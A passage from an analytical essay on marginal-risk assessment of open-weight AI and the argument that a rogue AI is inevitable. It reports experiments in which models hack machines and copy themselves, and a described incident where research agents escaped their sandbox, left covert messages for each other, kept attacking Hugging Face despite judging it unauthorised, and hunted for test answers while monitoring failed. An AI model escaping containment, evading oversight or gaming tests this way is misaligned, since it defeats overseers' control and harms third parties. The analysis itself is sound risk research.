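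The low rating from 2024 is hard to defend for GLM-5.3 against either of the first two baselines, unless one assumes that attackers already have unrestricted use of the best closed models. Defenders did get better tools first, and Fasano and colleagues note that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But this head start lasted less than five months, and finding a flaw protects users only after someone writes a fix and they install it. Assessing defenders' access therefore now means judging whether they can act quickly enough. A small organisation running old software may be less able to do so than a large one with a security team.

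### How OpenAI chose its baselines for gpt-oss

Developers have to choose a baseline before release, when there are no real attacks to examine. OpenAI described how it did this for gpt-oss, an open model it released in August 2025, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The paper objected that developers usually test the version they release, although a determined attacker would modify it. Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to make the most dangerous version themselves.

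They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, data on the harmful subject and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They played this attacker using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding the outputs the trainer wants. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they also trained it on specialist material and taught it to search the web more effectively. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles with a hidden answer.

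The team compared the results with those of three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and one closed model, OpenAI's own o3. For biology, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent the most an attacker could get from o3 by evading its safeguards.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. But without browsing, another open model usually scored about as well as the released version of gpt-oss. The cybersecurity training helped little. The modified model remained below o3, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or giving up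 on a promising approach, which more hacking practice did not fix.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available but did not significantly advance it. They say these findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The team did not give the rival open models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated those models and overestimated how much more dangerous gpt-oss was. The comparison with o3 could understate the danger, because the public could not use a version of o3 that never refused. If o3's safeguards kept out most attackers, an open model of similar ability would add more risk than the scores suggest. OpenAI had also judged o3 to be below its fixed threshold for high capability, so a model that did no better than o3 was probably below it too, whatever other developers had released.

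The team wrote that developers should consider absolute risk as well as comparing models, because a series of open releases could gradually reach high or critical levels without a clear jump in any one release.

### The shifting baseline

Suppose the risk of some harm starts at 100 and each of ten open models raises it by 5% from its level just before release. The first model raises the risk to 105, the second to 110.25, and the tenth to 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163. Every developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of 5%, even though together they have raised the risk by 63%. A rule against raising the risk by more than 10% from its level just before release would allow all ten models. A rule against raising it more than 10% above the original 100 would block the second model.

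A 2025 ICML paper distinguishes two baselines. The pre-AI baseline is the world without these models, so it stays fixed. The post-AI baseline includes the models already in use, so it rises whenever someone releases a better one. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, discussed the problem of the moving baseline in October 2025. The figures in the sum are invented, and nobody can measure the risk of a cyberattack to within 5%. Real steps can also be much larger, as the scores of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 show. But the objection holds as long as developers keep comparing their models with the latest release and the small additions accumulate.

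A good defence of the relative comparison is that a developer controls only its own releases. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another does not reduce what they can do, but it deprives researchers and companies of whatever the new model would have offered. Under a pre-AI baseline, the tenth developer would be held responsible for the risk that the other nine created. The post-AI baseline therefore seems right for a decision about one model, provided that the existing model is as capable, as cheap and as easy to modify as the new one.

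This defence is weaker when no equivalent model exists yet. A developer might argue that someone else will release one within 4 to 7 months anyway, so its release only brings the harm forward. Kapoor and colleagues allow hypothetical baselines. But the prediction depends partly on what developers decide, and if each of them acts on it, they make it come true. Even if the prediction is correct, releasing early takes away several months that defenders could have used to prepare.

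Governments face a different decision from the developer's because they can set rules for all ten releases at once and have to deal with the total risk. They also need the fixed baseline to see how much the risk has changed. A developer can report both figures with little extra work, as OpenAI more or less did when it compared gpt-oss with rival models and with its own threshold.

Either comparison requires proper testing, and most open models have not had it. RAND reported in May 2026 that only one of 37 open model families met all of the evaluation practices it proposed. If developers do not know what an attacker can do with earlier models, they cannot say how much a new one adds.

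## Applying the test to the rogue AI argument

Kapoor and colleagues designed their test for deliberate misuse and expressly set AI takeover aside as speculative, so applying it to the rogue AI argument extends it beyond its original scope. The extension is modest if someone deliberately builds a destructive system, because an analyst can still describe the attacker and their resources, but larger if a developer accidentally loses control of a system, because there is no attacker.

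### The premises

People make the argument in several forms and rarely spell out every step. This version has four premises:

1. It will become possible to build an AI system that can cause a catastrophe on its own.
2. The means of building one will become cheap and widespread, and nobody will be able to recall them.
3. Among the many people and organisations with the means, at least one will build such a system, through malice or carelessness.
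4. Defences will fail against at least one such system.

If all four premises are true, a catastrophe follows. But it is inevitable only if each premise is certain. If each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is about 41% likely.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, provide much of the argument for the third premise. They argue that when many people have access to a dangerous technology, one of them is enough to cause devastation, even without malicious intent. If most research groups think a model is too dangerous to release but one disagrees, that group can still release it and expose everyone to the danger. But they do not claim that catastrophe is inevitable. They call the risks serious "but not insurmountable" and propose ways to reduce them.

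Others expect dangerous AI to spread mainly because training it gets cheaper, even if no leading developer releases its weights, much as strong encryption spread beyond governments once computing was cheap. In another version of the argument, which depends less on diffusion, competition drives developers to build powerful AI before they know how to give it the right goals, and a system with almost any wrong goal has a reason to disempower the people who could switch it off.

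### What AI systems can do on their own

A rogue AI that could copy itself to new computers would be hard to stop. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in May. An AI agent had to break into another computer, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the copy. An attempt succeeded if the copy answered requests.

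| Model | Type | Successes | Runs without a refusal | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | closed | 2 | 36 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | closed | 29 | 36 | 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | closed | 0 | 47 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | closed | 12 | 36 | 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | open | 9 | 47 | 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open | 16 | 48 | 59 |

Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their success rates, which are 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for Qwen3.6-27B. Excluding them seems reasonable for open models, since users can remove the refusals. The closed models could not access their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their results therefore measure the skills needed for replication, not replication of the model itself.

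In a further test, Qwen3.6-27B received a single instruction and copied itself through three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next machine without human help.

However, the targets were easy because each had one simple flaw, no active defences and login details that the agent could find, and the instructions named the target. Outside the laboratory, an agent would also have to find vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors (GPUs), which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle. The tests show that one part of the first premise is already possible under favourable conditions, but not that an AI system could survive a determined effort to remove it, let alone cause a catastrophe.

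They also measured whether models could replicate, not whether they would try to. According to Air and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This is reassuring about accidents but much less so about deliberate misuse, because a person can tell a model to replicate, as the researchers did.

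Researchers disagree about how easily defenders would notice a model spreading. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) expects the covert spread of a current large model to be easy to detect because such models need so much computing power. Air and colleagues agree that copying leaves signs, such as large file transfers, but point out that these are routine at AI companies. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median organisation takes 10 days to detect an intrusion. Hintze did not test the claim about detection, and Qwen3.6-27B needs only a single GPU. The largest models, which could do the most harm, are probably also the easiest to detect.

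### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems without anyone telling them to. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had entered part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could attack software, with their safeguards reduced, in an environment that should have had no open internet access. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get online and then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI found no sign of a wider aim.

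OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. Agents that should have worked separately had found a way to leave each other messages. Some reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but the attack continued. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible.

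An OpenAI team had noticed some of the messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand their significance. OpenAI's monitoring did not flag the activity that led to its investigation until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

The agents acted outside effective control for days, but they were not a rogue AI in the full sense, because they were trying to get test answers rather than cause destruction, and people stopped them. The incident does support the third premise's claim about carelessness, because a well-resourced developer failed to contain its own models and missed early warnings.

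The incident does not support the idea that open release creates the danger. The developer was closed, and an open model helped with the defence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. It then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

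Still, OpenAI could deactivate the research model and restrict access to its weights. Nobody could have done that with an open model that thousands of people had downloaded. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

### Open release and other routes

The second premise concerns diffusion by any route. A capability can spread when a developer releases a model's weights, or when someone steals them, sells access to a closed model or trains an equivalent one. A marginal-risk assessment of open release tests only whether release makes a difference. If it finds that release adds little risk, that may be because the capability is harmless or because it will spread anyway.

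Independent training is hard to rule out in the long run. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would cost around $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. If the cost of matching them halved every year, it would be under $6,000 after ten years. This rate is only illustrative, and the most capable models cost far more than Llama 2 did. But unless costs stop falling, withholding a model's weights delays the spread of its capabilities without preventing it.

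Marginal risk can therefore be low even when absolute risk is high. Suppose that once a capability is widespread, it carries a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, and that it will be widespread in six months whatever one developer does. If the developer releases its model now, the chance of catastrophe over the next 100 years is 63.4%. If it waits, the chance is 63.2%. The developer would be right that its release adds only about 0.2 percentage points, but the risk to society is high either way.

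The same calculation weakens the case for restricting open models because of the rogue AI argument. If diffusion is inevitable, stopping one release does little more than delay it. Restrictions make more sense if they can slow diffusion by every important route, or if defenders can use the extra time to reduce the yearly risk.

### Whether someone will build one

There is already evidence that someone will try to create a rogue AI. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project called ChaosGPT turned the model into an agent and instructed it to "destroy humanity". According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the agent collected research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but could not plan far ahead, hack computers or spread. They also expect attempts from people who resent losing their jobs to AI, believe AI should replace humanity, or want to free chatbots they have grown attached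 to.

A motive is not enough to cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that about 3% of people are sociopaths or psychopaths, but very few people of any kind attempt mass murder. Those who want to cause a catastrophe often lack the skill. Uplift studies are useful because a large uplift would increase the number of capable attackers even if no more people wanted to attack.

Uplift studies are less useful for accidents, which depend on how AI systems themselves behave. Some critics doubt that a system with the wrong goals would attack people, because conflict usually leaves both sides worse off than a compromise would. They also think developers could use each generation of AI to help align the next. The usual reply is that people couldn't know whether a more powerful AI system would keep a bargain. Neither side of the debate has much direct evidence about systems that powerful.

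Many people will probably try to build a rogue AI once the means are widespread, and some developers will probably be careless. Whether any resulting system causes a catastrophe depends on its abilities and the defences against it.

### What "inevitable" requires

Something possible will eventually happen if its yearly chance stays the same, but it may never happen if that chance shrinks fast enough. So the common defence of the word "inevitable", that anything possible will happen given enough time and enough people, doesn't always hold.

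Let pₖ be the chance of a catastrophe in year k, given that none has happened before. The chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). As long as no single year makes catastrophe certain, this product falls towards zero only if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … grows without limit. The table shows four invented cases, each with p₁ = 1%.

| Yearly chance | Within 100 years | Ever |
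|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Falls by a twentieth each year | 18% | 18% |
| Halves each year | 2% | 2% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 5% | 100% |

In the last case, the yearly chance is 1%, then 0.5%, then 0.33%, and so on. Catastrophe is eventually certain, but the cumulative chance would take about 10³⁰ years to reach 50%. An event can be mathematically inevitable without being a practical concern. A catastrophe with an 18% chance of happening is far from inevitable, but it would justify enormous efforts to prevent it.

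The yearly chance of a rogue AI depends on how many attempts there are and how likely each one is to get past the defences. With 1,000 attempts a year and a 1 in 100,000 chance for each, the yearly chance is about 1%. If the spread of AI raises the number of attempts to 10,000 and defences stay the same, it rises to about 9.5%. If the number of attempts doubles every year, the success rate per attempt has to fall by three quarters every year for the yearly chance to halve. These figures treat attempts as independent, which real attempts are not, because a weakness that lets one through may let others through.

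The claim of inevitability therefore needs a danger that does not shrink fast enough as defences improve, though a rogue AI would need only one. The test covers this in its steps on existing defences and ease of defence, and the answer varies by threat. In computing, the power available to attackers has grown enormously since the 1970s without making the internet unusable, partly because defenders used the same advances. Defence looks harder in biology, where Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection.

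### The limits of this objection

History is a weak guide here. Nobody would be around to record a failure that ended civilisation, so a long record of survival is less reassuring than it looks. In the past, defenders also learned from attacks that did limited damage, but they would have no chance to learn if the first serious failure were irreversible.

Tests of current models are also weak evidence about future ones. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months.

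Loss of control also has no ordinary baseline. An analyst can count phishing attacks before and after a model's release, but there is no past rate of AI takeovers to subtract. The estimate of marginal risk therefore depends largely on which baseline the analyst chooses. It is the whole risk when compared with a world without advanced AI, but may be close to zero when compared with one where other developers have similar systems.

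Because of these limits, the test cannot refute the rogue AI argument. But the limits don't show that a rogue AI is inevitable either, because a lack of evidence about future defences doesn't mean those defences will fail.

### Resilience or limits on spread

In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the marginal risk framework, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* for resilience. They think limits on the spread of AI are hard to enforce and that one leak can defeat them. They would rather strengthen defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as secure software and screening by companies that make DNA.

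Kapoor and colleagues had earlier warned that concentration creates risks of its own. When many services depend on one model, a single flaw can affect them all, as happened with the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in widely used processors. Open models may reduce this danger because people can adapt them in different ways.

The case for limiting spread is strongest where defence is slow or costly, because some defenders may never have the money or staff to do it well. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that companies check who their customers are before giving them access to dangerous capabilities, and that developers show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophe before they release its weights. They admit that limits can be dangerous too, because a small group with sole control of powerful AI could use it to entrench a dictatorship, and they want that control to be democratically accountable.

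Limiting the spread of AI and building resilience can work together, since the delay from limits does little good unless defenders use it to fix software or prepare vaccines. Resilience helps however AI spreads, including through theft and independent training. But it offers little protection against a threat that nobody knows how to defend against, and in that case even an imperfect limit may be worth having.

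Some people think the danger lies with frontier developers rather than open models. These developers have the most capable systems first and sometimes test them with reduced safeguards, so a rogue AI could emerge from one of their laboratories before diffusion matters. The Hugging Face incident and Claude Opus 4.6's higher success rate in the replication tests support this view. Yet Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the capabilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer delays releases because of it. Limits on open models would not address this danger. The companies would need better containment and monitoring, and outsiders would need to be able to check that these measures work.
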